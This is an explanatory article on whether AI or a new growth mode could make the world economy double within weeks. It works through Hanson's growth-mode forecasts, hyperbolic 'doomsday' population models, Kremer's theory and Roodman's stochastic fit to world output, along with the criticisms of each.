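# Could the world economy come to double within weeks, and what would that require?

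## What do growth rates and doubling times mean, and what drives growth today?

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists measure it for the world by gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all final goods and services produced in a year. GWP has grown by a little over 3 percent a year since 2000, fast enough to double in about two decades. The economist Robin Hanson has forecast an economy that doubles within weeks, and several later studies examine whether artificial intelligence (AI) could push growth to 30 percent a year or far beyond.

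GWP adds up the gross domestic product (GDP) of every country. It counts only final goods, those that go to their last user, so it includes a loaf of bread but not the flour used to make it, which the price of the loaf already covers. Callen notes in *Gross Domestic Product*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, that GDP leaves out unpaid work at home and does not subtract wear on machines and buildings. Statisticians value output at current prices, then remove inflation with a price index called the deflator. If the money value of output rises 5 percent while prices rise 2 percent, real growth is about 3 percent. The correction matters here because hyperinflation can double the money value of output within weeks even if production does not rise.

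### From a growth rate to a doubling time

If output grows by a fraction $g$ each year, it doubles after $T$ years, where

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

For low rates there is a shortcut: divide 70 by the percentage. At 3 percent that gives 23 years, which is right. At 100 percent it gives 0.7 years, which is wrong, since an economy that grows by 100 percent a year takes exactly one year to double. For the rates that recur in the debate, the full formula gives these values:

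| Growth a year | Output after one year, as a multiple | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 1.03 | 23 years |
| 30 percent | 1.3 | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | 1.5 | 1.7 years |
| 100 percent | 2 | 1 year |
| 1,000 percent | 11 | 3.5 months |
| about 410,000 percent | about 4,100 | 1 month |
| about 6.7 billion percent | about 67 million | 2 weeks |

Even growth of 1,000 percent a year is slower than doubling within weeks, because each doubling takes about fifteen weeks. That is about three and a half doublings a year, compared with 26 for an economy that doubles every two weeks. At such speeds, annual GWP is an awkward measure because most of a year's output would come from its last few weeks. The multiples for the two fastest cases therefore compare the pace of production at the start and end of a year.

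Much of the literature uses a lower threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calls growth explosive when GWP rises by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the modern rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened this definition by requiring GWP to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out recoveries. A world economy that lost 40 percent of its output in a disaster and then grew 40 percent would still be at only 84 percent of its old peak. Later work, such as *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), still uses the threshold.

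Explosive growth in this sense, at 30 percent a year, is much closer to the present economy's growth than to doubling in weeks. Moving from 3 to 30 percent a year shortens the doubling time by a factor of about nine, and getting from there to two weeks would shorten it by a further factor of nearly seventy. An argument that makes 30 percent growth plausible therefore falls far short of showing that the economy could double in two weeks.

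### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows exponentially grows by the same percentage each period, so its doubling time is also constant. Measured at equal intervals, it might be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with each increase larger than the last.

Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising. In double-exponential growth, that rate rises exponentially. In the series 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, for example, the value doubles once in the first step, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The values soon become absurdly large but remain finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, derive such a path for consumption in an economy where machines build machines and the number that one machine can build in a year grows at a constant percentage rate.

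In hyperbolic growth, doubling times shrink as output grows. Suppose output goes from 1 to 2 in ten years, from 2 to 4 in five, from 4 to 8 in two and a half, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. These times add up to twenty years, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings before year 20 and infinite output at year 20, which mathematicians call a singularity. No real economy can reach infinite output, so a hyperbolic formula must stop describing the economy at some earlier point, and how short doubling times get depends on when that happens.

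Exponential growth can be told apart from other curves in data because, each time the economy doubles in size, the amount it adds each year doubles too. But according to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, each doubling of the world economy over the long run multiplied the yearly addition by roughly 2.8 to 3.4, although growth in the 20th century fell well behind that trend.

### What goes into output

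Growth theory looks for the causes of these curves in the inputs to production. A production function is a formula that gives output from inputs, usually capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), labour, and technology, meaning the stock of knowledge about how to use the other two. A bakery's output depends on its ovens, its bakers and its recipes. A common textbook form is

$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}\,L^{2/3}$$

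where $Y$ is output, $A$ technology, $K$ capital and $L$ labour. The exponent on capital reflects the third or so of income that goes to capital's owners. With workers and technology fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only 26 percent, and it takes eight times the machines to double output. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Beyond some point every worker already has as many machines as one person can run.

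An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of that input. Capital is accumulable because steel can be used to build new steel mills, but making more steel doesn't add adult workers to next year's labour force.

Returns to scale describe what happens to output when all inputs grow by the same factor. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses the example of a factory. Adding a second factory with identical land, machines and workers should double output, which means returns to those inputs are constant. The second factory can use the same blueprints as the first because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of a design doesn't prevent others from using it. If the blueprints also get better, output more than doubles, so returns to machines, workers and ideas taken together are increasing. In the textbook formula, doubling $K$ and $L$ doubles output,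 and doubling $A$ as well quadruples it.

Whether growth accelerates depends only on the returns to accumulable inputs. If doubling all of these inputs more than doubles output, reinvesting the larger output increases the inputs by a still larger proportion, and the growth rate rises. Davidson adds the condition that the returns to research must not diminish too steeply.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is one half. For taxis and drivers it is near zero, since a second taxi is of little use without a second driver. Adding machines to a fixed number of workers can raise output without limit only if the elasticity is at least one. Suppose one machine and one worker make 1 unit, the two inputs have equal weight,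 and the elasticity is one half. Ten machines with the same worker then make 1.8 units, a thousand make just under 2, and no number of machines can make more than 2. If machines and workers were perfect substitutes, a thousand machines and one worker would make about 500. Today's elasticity between capital and labour is no greater than one, according to the evidence that Trammell and Korinek cite.

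### Why growth per person has stayed near 2 percent

Income per person in the United States has grown by around 2 percent a year for 150 years, a roughly twentyfold rise. Economists often use the country as their example of the frontier, the places with the most advanced technology and highest incomes, where growth cannot come from copying someone richer. Growth has not been perfectly steady. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, reports that US output per hour of work rose 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has risen 1.6 percent a year since. Davidson also notes that the trend is less striking in England and Western Europe. Still, US growth does not appear to have accelerated, which needs explaining because both electric light and the internet arrived during this period.

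In the usual explanation, capital accumulates as output grows but labour does not, so labour is the scarcer input and limits total output. Sustained growth then needs technology that makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek put the pace of that improvement in the developed world at about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. As workers become more productive, output rises and a steady share of it is invested in new capital, so capital and output grow at the same rate.

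The supply of labour used to respond more to economic output. In farming societies, more food allowed the population to grow, and more people had more ideas. Davidson dates the end of this pattern to about 1880, when people in developed countries began to have fewer children even as incomes rose. Since then, extra output has made people richer and better educated but has not increased their number.

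That leaves the question of why technology itself does not speed up, given that each idea can serve the whole world at once. Jones writes the growth of the stock of ideas as

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the percentage growth rate of ideas and $R$ is the number of researchers. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas, $A$, grows. The left side stays constant only if $R^{\lambda}$ rises as fast as $A^{\beta}$, so ideas grow in the long run at $\lambda n/\beta$, where $n$ is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 3, Jones's rough value for the US economy, the number of researchers must grow by 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing by 1 percent. If it stops rising, the growth of ideas fades toward zero. Economists call such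 models semi-endogenous because they explain where ideas come from but take population growth as given. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same result to automated researchers, and a fixed population of them cannot sustain exponential growth in such a model either.

The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes largely from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). For the US economy, the paper measures the yield of research by productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra machines and workers do not account for. It measures research effort by spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the wages of highly educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Since the 1930s, effort had risen 23-fold, while growth per unit of effort had fallen 41-fold. The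 growth rate itself had fallen by less than half, because the extra researchers made up for most of the decline. The later, published version expresses the same finding as a halving of research productivity every 13 years, in a passage quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*.

Totals of this kind could mislead because, in an economy that keeps inventing new kinds of product, researchers may be spread over more products while research on each one stays as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at particular fields. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell about 5 percent a year for seed yields and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms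 they sampled. Productivity declined in almost every field they studied, though at widely varying rates.

In Jones's accounting, population growth supplied only 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth per person in the United States since the 1950s. A growing share of the workforce in research supplied 0.7, rising education about 0.5, and a higher share of people in work 0.2. Better use of talent and other resources, partly from declining discrimination against women and Black Americans, supplied another 0.3. Jones describes the split as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the figures for research and population rest on an assumed degree of increasing returns. Whatever the exact figures, years of schooling cannot rise forever, and neither can the share of people who do research. If those sources run out and nothing replaces them, growth will slow to well below 2 percent.

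Steady growth is more robust in some other theories. In economist Pietro Peretto's 2020 model, research has increasing returns, but new firms keep entering and research is divided among more of them, which keeps growth constant. Davidson objects that the model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, which conflicts with the market concentration seen in many industries. Davidson assigns about 75 percent probability to the view that population growth ultimately explains the modern trend.

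On that view, the record of 2 percent growth is weak evidence that growth cannot be faster. Jones argues, in an article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), that electricity, engines, antibiotics and semiconductors did not change the long-run growth rate. This could mean that great inventions do not raise growth. Jones (2025) suggests another reading, that they kept growth from falling and that AI may do no more than that for a while. Yet in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence would raise the growth rate. None of the earlier inventions let an economy build workers and researchers out of its own output.

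## Where does the forecast of an economy doubling in weeks come from?

The forecast goes back to Robin Hanson of George Mason University, who fitted curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided that history into growth modes, long eras with a roughly constant doubling time. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters and about every 900 years among farmers, and it now doubles within a couple of decades. If another mode follows and outpaces industry by as much as industry outpaced farming, the economy could double every two weeks or so.

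Hanson's estimate of the economy's next doubling time shortened as the work went on. Hanson's June 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put it between one month and four years. The May 2000 revision reduced this to weeks. In a later abstract, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time in days.

### Two million years of output

Direct estimates of world output go back only a century or two. For earlier dates, Hanson used a series that the economic historian DeLong (1998) built from population figures. Until 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so output grew mostly through population growth. DeLong estimated output per person using a linear relation between income and population growth, which seems to hold when incomes are low.

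DeLong's figures for dates before 10,000 BC came from a single source, published in 1960. Hanson replaced them with newer estimates, based partly on genetic evidence, of about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 points, and its unit is the income that keeps one person at subsistence.

### Four exponentials, or three

Hanson first described the series as a sum of exponentials:

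$$Y(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i\,2^{\,t/T_i}$$

Here $Y$ is world output, $c_i$ is the size of one part of the economy at the starting date and $T_i$ is its doubling time. Each part grows at its own constant rate. A fast-growing part that starts tiny makes no visible difference for a long time, then overtakes the rest within a few of its own doublings. From then on, the whole economy grows at that part's rate.

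One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no familiar era. It seems to be there only because the passage from farming to industry was slower than a sum of three terms allows. Hanson therefore tried three terms with an adjustable transition, joining an old part of the economy, $x$, to a new part, $y$:

$$C = \left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. With $a = 1$ it is a plain sum. With a very large $a$ the total equals whichever part is larger, so growth switches abruptly to the new rate. The total's growth rate is an average of the two parts' growth rates, weighted by $x^a$ and $y^a$. When $a$ is close to zero, those weights shift very slowly.

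| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Began to dominate | Doubling time, three-term CES | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The sum of four exponentials has an average error of 1.8 percent, and the CES version has one of 1.7 percent. The best-fitting simple hyperbola has an average error of 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004.

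In the CES fit, the power $a$ is 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Hanson attributes farming's sharp takeover to hunters and farmers competing for the same land and labour. He attributes the much lower value for industry to industry and farming helping each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farms.

This gradual transition explains the odd date of 2020. The date was 2019 in an earlier draft, and the programmer Hal Finney at first took it for a typo in an exchange with Hanson in March 2000. In this fit, the old part of the economy was still larger than the new part when Hanson was writing. The economy would eventually double every 6.3 years, but at the crossover in 2020 growth would be only halfway to that rate, with output doubling every twelve or thirteen years.

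### From past jumps to the next one

Hanson assumed that the next jump in growth would resemble earlier ones. In the CES fit, farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Hanson took a third ratio from biology. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, so the hunters' economy grew some 152 times as fast as brains had. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by these three ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

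The same procedure gives a much wider range of answers when applied to the sum of four exponentials. In that model, the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, and the earlier speed-ups range from about 4-fold to about 270-fold. The next doubling time could then be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The shortest of these is under three weeks, and the longest exceeds the 2.6 years implied by 30 percent annual growth. Hanson preferred the CES fit, and the forecast of a doubling within weeks depends largely on that choice.

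In October 2000 Hanson issued a substantially revised version. Its abstract keeps the three modes and describes each as multiplying world output by a few hundred and growing a hundred times faster than the one before. That multiple fits the May figures, in which output grew nearly 500-fold under hunting and about 200-fold under farming. The conclusion became slightly bolder, with the doubling time changing from "perhaps as short as two weeks" to "roughly two weeks or less". Holden Karnofsky quotes the later passage in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

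Hanson also worked through a scenario in which the new growth mode doubles the economy every 2.3 weeks, blends with industry as slowly as industry blended with farming, and first becomes noticeable in 2041. Growth that year would be just 6 percent above its previous rate, say 4.2 percent instead of 4. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

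### The 2008 version

Hanson brought the forecast to a wider public in 2008 with *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum. It leaves out the formulas and compares the eras directly. Farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold, so a similar change now would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. Within two more years it might grow a million-fold, which takes twenty doublings. A transition like the one to farming would be even more sudden.

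The arithmetic in that version does not quite work. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. Getting a range of roughly a week to a month requires starting from the 6.3 years of the CES fit. Arnold Kling, another economist, granted in a 2008 discussion of the article that monthly doubling would require "ridiculously fast productivity gains" by present standards. But he added that the previous 50 years would have looked just as ridiculous in 1500.

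### How well the two fits have predicted growth

Much depends on which fit is better, but their errors on past data are almost identical. They differ more in how well they predict later growth. Hanson refitted both formulas using only data up to 1900 and predicted how much output would grow by 2000. The sum of four gave a factor of 35, close to the 37 in DeLong's series. The CES version gave only 22, because it put the arrival of industry around 2060. It still recovered nearly the same final doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, so Hanson concluded that these models predict growth rates better than dates.

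The sum of four also fits growth since 2000 better than the CES formula does. With its published values, the CES formula implies average growth of about 5.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2026, against about 4.6 percent for the sum of four. GWP has actually grown by a little over 3 percent a year.

Part of that gap comes from how DeLong measured output. DeLong reckoned that about three-quarters of modern spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800, and so "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per person since then by an extra factor of four. Hanson used this version of the series. Spread evenly over two centuries, the adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, which would put recent growth at around 4 percent. That is fairly close to the sum-of-four fit but well below the CES fit, which has a doubling time of 6.3 years, faster than any period has yet shown.

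The forecast changes a good deal with the starting point, as the table shows. The last row replaces the fitted industrial doubling time with a doubling time of two decades, based on growth since 2000.

| Doubling time of industry | Assumed speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (CES fit) | 144 to 246 times | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years (sum of four) | 4 to 270 times | 3 weeks to 4 years |
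| 15 years (2008 article) | 60 to 250 times | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| 20 years (growth since 2000) | 45 to 246 times | 4 weeks to 5 months |

Even in the last row, the economy doubles at least twice a year. The forecast of doubling within weeks is fragile, but any speed-up on the scale of the two that Hanson identifies would take growth far beyond the 30 percent threshold.

### Few transitions and poor data

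It is harder to say whether to expect a speed-up on that scale, because there are only two economic examples in history. The brain-size comparison gives a third ratio, but Hanson acknowledges that brain growth is not obviously growth in world output. All three ratios fall between 144 and 246, but this agreement depends on which fit is used. In the other fit, the step from farming to industry splits into two smaller ones, of about 15-fold and 4-fold.

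The older data are weak too. McEvedy and Jones, whose atlas supplied most of the population figures back to 10,000 BC, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). The researcher Ben Garfinkel writes in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the widely used estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, which DeLong's series shares, seem to derive from one speculative paragraph. Those centuries cover much of the farming era, so the 909-year doubling time rests partly on that paragraph. An average error of 1.7 percent means little when the data are so uncertain.

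The comparison with the hyperbola is also not entirely fair, because each of Hanson's formulas has eight adjustable numbers and a standard hyperbola has three. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that it isn't enough to check how well the best set of three exponentials fits. A model with more adjustable numbers spreads its probability over more possible histories, so any one setting of them starts out less likely. David Roodman, who built a statistical model of the same history, added in that discussion that Hanson never specified how the errors should behave, which leaves no rigorous way to rank the fits. Hanson's main errors come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so they are not independent from one point to the next.

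### Dates that have passed

Hanson estimated the timing the same way as the speed. If industry multiplies output by as much as farming or hunting did before giving way to something faster, the CES fit puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had already passed when the paper was revised in 2000, and no new mode has appeared in the quarter of a century since. In the 2008 article, Hanson counted nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, and inferred that "we seem already overdue".

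The missed dates, which that reading treats as a sign that the transition is near, could equally be evidence that the number of doublings per era follows no rule. Hanson also offered other ways to count. Sixteen doublings, as in the era of brain growth, would put the transition in the 2070s. Counting only the doublings of the industrial part after it comes to dominate in 2020 gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Because so many counts are defensible, the model is compatible with almost any date in this century or early in the next. DeLong's adjustment, a fourfold multiplier, accounts for two of industry's ten or so doublings. Without it, industry would have had about as many doublings as farming and hunting, and the transition would not be clearly overdue.

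### A pattern without a cause

A curve can fit past growth without explaining why growth changed. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that Hanson's sum, taken literally, implies that the processes behind every later economic revolution were already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, each growing at its own fixed rate. Tracing industry back that far at a 15-year doubling time means halving its output about 130,000 times.

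Hanson suggested a more plausible reading. A new mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can start, or a larger economy may make more attempts to find one. Once it exists, the new mode should be visible as a small, fast-growing activity inside the slow economy. Hanson's example is science, where the number of journals doubled every 15 years from about 1750, while the world economy then took about a century to double. More than a century later, the whole economy was growing roughly as fast as the number of journals had.

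If the next mode works the same way, something should already be doubling every few weeks, or start doing so before the transition. Hanson's candidate in the 2000 paper is computer hardware, which he says doubles every one to two years. An economy growing at that pace would be explosive by any definition, but its doubling time would still be 26 to 52 times longer than two weeks. Hanson admitted that it is "hard to see in much detail" how the economy could grow so fast.

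The 2008 article puts more weight on a cause, machines that can do most human mental work. Human time is the scarcest input in the economy, and wages alone make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Hanson expected such machines to come from copying human brains in software, which Kling thought impossible because a brain depends on the experiences of its body. The economic argument depends only on whether machines can do the work, not on how people build them. But the article doesn't derive a doubling time from this cause. The week-to-month figure comes from the historical ratios alone, and the economic explanation has to come from Hanson's separate growth models.

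Stuart Armstrong proposed a test called *Counterfactual resiliency*, which a model fails if history could easily have changed its inputs without changing the event it is meant to predict. He considered a history in which wild crops were richer and farmers' output doubled every 450 years. Hanson's method would then give a next doubling time anywhere from five days to five weeks, but it is hard to see why richer crops in prehistory should affect how fast an automated economy can grow. Armstrong concluded that Hanson's model fails the test.

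Hanson defends using the pattern because it is one of the few concrete guides available. In his 2008 article, he concedes that it would be foolish to be confident that the pattern will continue, but says it would also be foolish to ignore it. He adds that forecasts of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. Karnofsky similarly sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, but accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

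Hanson has also proposed testing his model against prehistory. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was fully established 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He cited stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with features of much later villages. These finds support his model only weakly, because any theory of gradual acceleration would predict them. Smooth acceleration is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's own CES fit, in which farming displaced hunting abruptly.

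### Did growth really move in phases?

Garfinkel gives a case for distinct phases that does not depend on Hanson's curves, which is that different things drove growth in each era. Human evolution may have been the main force for most of the hunting era. Farmers grew richer or more numerous by clearing land, spreading better crops and animals, and accumulating tools and livestock, which people on the move could not do. Industrial economies added fossil fuels, mass education, modern finance and organised research. In modern countries, bad institutions can hold growth back for decades and growth can surge once they improve, so earlier societies may have had many such obstacles.

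Christiano accepted much of this for farming. If total food is the food people find plus the food they grow, growth speeds up once the amount they grow becomes large. He thought the Industrial Revolution was a harder case, because having many causes makes a sudden break less likely unless they all changed together. Garfinkel replied that they do seem to have changed within the same few centuries, and that economic historians often describe them as a causal chain, although how each led to the next remains somewhat mysterious.

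Christiano also doubted that growth had been steady within the farming era. World population grew about fivefold from the year 0 to 1700. Had it grown at the same rate over the previous ten thousand years, it would have increased 13,000-fold, from 4 million people at the dawn of farming to more than 50 billion by the year 0. Growth must therefore have sped up during the era, unless the early population figures are badly wrong, which they may be. Christiano calculated that if population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same method implies earlier growth of about a hundredfold, which is far more believable.

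Roodman's model assumes no separate growth phases, but its results modestly support them. When fitted to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. Roodman therefore thinks that growth may well accelerate in episodes, but he puts significant weight on the possibility that those episodes are all in the past. Garfinkel likewise finds that the evidence fits a one-off modern transition at least as well as continuous acceleration.

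Past accelerations in growth make it harder to assume that the future will resemble the last century. Christiano reads the record as showing that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so again soon, which he summed up as "maybe, maybe not". Roodman noticed that Hanson's pattern implies even faster growth if it continues. If a mode that doubles every two weeks lasts for ten doublings, it ends within five months, and a successor 150 times faster would double in a little over two hours. If ever faster modes kept following without end, output would become infinite at a finite date, as in the hyperbolic models that Hanson set out to replace. Hanson expected physical limits to intervene within a few decades at most, so he too expected the pattern to break, and the historical ratios don't show whether it will break before or after the next transition.

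## Does the long history of growth point to a singularity?

Hanson's growth modes divide history into separate eras. An older line of work fits a single curve to the whole record, in which growth speeds up continuously as the population or the economy gets larger. If extended forward, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and in most published fits that date falls in this century.

### The hyperbolic equation

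Let $y$ be the size of the population or of output. The equation behind these forecasts is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}$$

where $s$ sets the overall pace and $B$ measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by $y$ gives the growth rate, $s\,y^{B}$. If $B$ is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If $B$ is one, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

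Collecting the terms in $y$ on one side and integrating from a starting size $y_0$ gives

$$y^{-B} = y_0^{-B} - sBt$$

When $B$ is positive, the right side falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at $t_c = y_0^{-B}/(sB)$. At that moment $y$ is infinite. Written in terms of the time left, the solution is

$$y = \left[\,sB\,(t_c - t)\,\right]^{-1/B}$$

The time left before the singularity is $1/(sBy^{B})$, which depends only on the current size of $y$. Each time $y$ doubles, the time left shrinks to $2^{-B}$ of what it was. Each doubling therefore uses up the same fraction of the remaining time and takes $2^{-B}$ times as long as the one before. That is half as long when $B$ is 1, and 68 percent as long when $B$ is 0.55.

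AI Impacts sees growth rates in the long-run data rising roughly linearly with the size of the world economy and population, which would put $B$ near 1.

### The doomsday of November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied the equation to world population. They worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois and started from a contrast with other species. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. People can communicate and form what the three called coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming nature and might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

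$$N = \frac{179\ \text{billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The exponent is $1/B$, so $B$ is almost exactly 1. The formula differed from the population estimates by about 7 percent on average, and the predicted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have used the population evidence of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

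The fitted date is Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020). The paper was partly a joke. It forecast that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. The day has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive.

Population did not simply fall behind the curve from the start:

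| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the date. But the population growth rate had peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968, and during the 1980s it was 1.8 percent a year, compared with the formula's prediction of about 2.4 percent. The lead built up in the 1960s hid this slowdown for decades, so a curve that closely fits total population is weak evidence that growth is still accelerating. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), demographers criticised the formula from early on, and it began to diverge visibly from the data in the late 1970s.

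Human biology would have stopped population from following the curve in any case. Sixty years before the singularity, the formula has population doubling in about 30 years, roughly one human generation. The next doublings would take 15 years and then seven and a half, too short for newborns to grow up and have children. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) uses the human life span as the natural cutoff, so population should leave the hyperbola once the time left before the singularity is no longer than a life span.

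### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and colleagues gave no economic reason for the acceleration. Kremer (1993) offered one in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, based on two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that whenever income rises above subsistence, population grows until crowding on the land brings income back down. Better technology then leads to more people instead of richer people. If land is fixed and output is $A\,p^{\alpha}$, where $A$ is technology and $p$ is population, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports $1/(1-\alpha)$ percent more people, or 3 percent more if $\alpha$ is two-thirds.

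The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Because everyone can use the same idea, technology grows at a rate $g\,p$, in proportion to the number of people. Putting the two together gives

$$\frac{\dot p}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\;p$$

which is the hyperbolic equation with $B$ equal to 1. More people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people. The argument applies to the world as a whole, or to any region cut off from the rest. It does not imply that populous countries grow faster, since ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can put other people's inventions to use.

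Kremer tested the equation on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Annual growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the equation requires. When Kremer estimated the power $B$ from the data, it was 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Other weightings and end dates gave values from 0.9 to 1.4.

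A second test does not rely on the unreliable record of ancient growth rates. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with more land, which started with more people, should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them.

| Region | Land, square km | People per square km, about 1500 |
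|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 |

The level of technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with land area, there would be a 1 in 120 chance of this order.

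That is good evidence that population size mattered, though the five regions also differ in climate, crops and animals. It is weaker evidence for Kremer's exact equation. When the model's pace is set to match the Old World, it gives a density of 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table.

Kremer did not expect the acceleration to last. People need time to multiply, so once technology improves fast enough, population cannot keep up and income per person rises. Above some level of income, parents choose to have fewer children. In the full version of the model, population growth speeds up for most of history and then declines because people have become rich, even without famine or ecological collapse.

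### Roodman's estimate for world output

Output could in principle keep accelerating after population stops. In his 2020 paper, posted as a preprint in May 2026, Roodman fitted the equation to GWP. The series starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (four million people living on $400 a year each) and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

The paper treats chance in a new way. Most earlier studies fitted a smooth curve to the data over time and treated the gaps between the two as errors, as though a plague lowered one data point without affecting later ones. Kremer instead explained each period's growth from the population at its start, but did not work out how shocks within a period alter the growth that follows. In Roodman's model, shocks arrive continuously and change the size of the economy, which affects all later growth. Informally, the growth rate at each moment is $s\,y^{B}$,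 minus a small rate of decay, plus a random shock. A simulated history can therefore run thousands of years ahead of or behind the real one.

The preferred fit gives a $B$ of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations starting from 2019 output, half the runs reach infinite output by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The probability of never reaching it is about one in $10^{69}$. This calculation assumes the equation is right, so it doesn't measure how likely that is.

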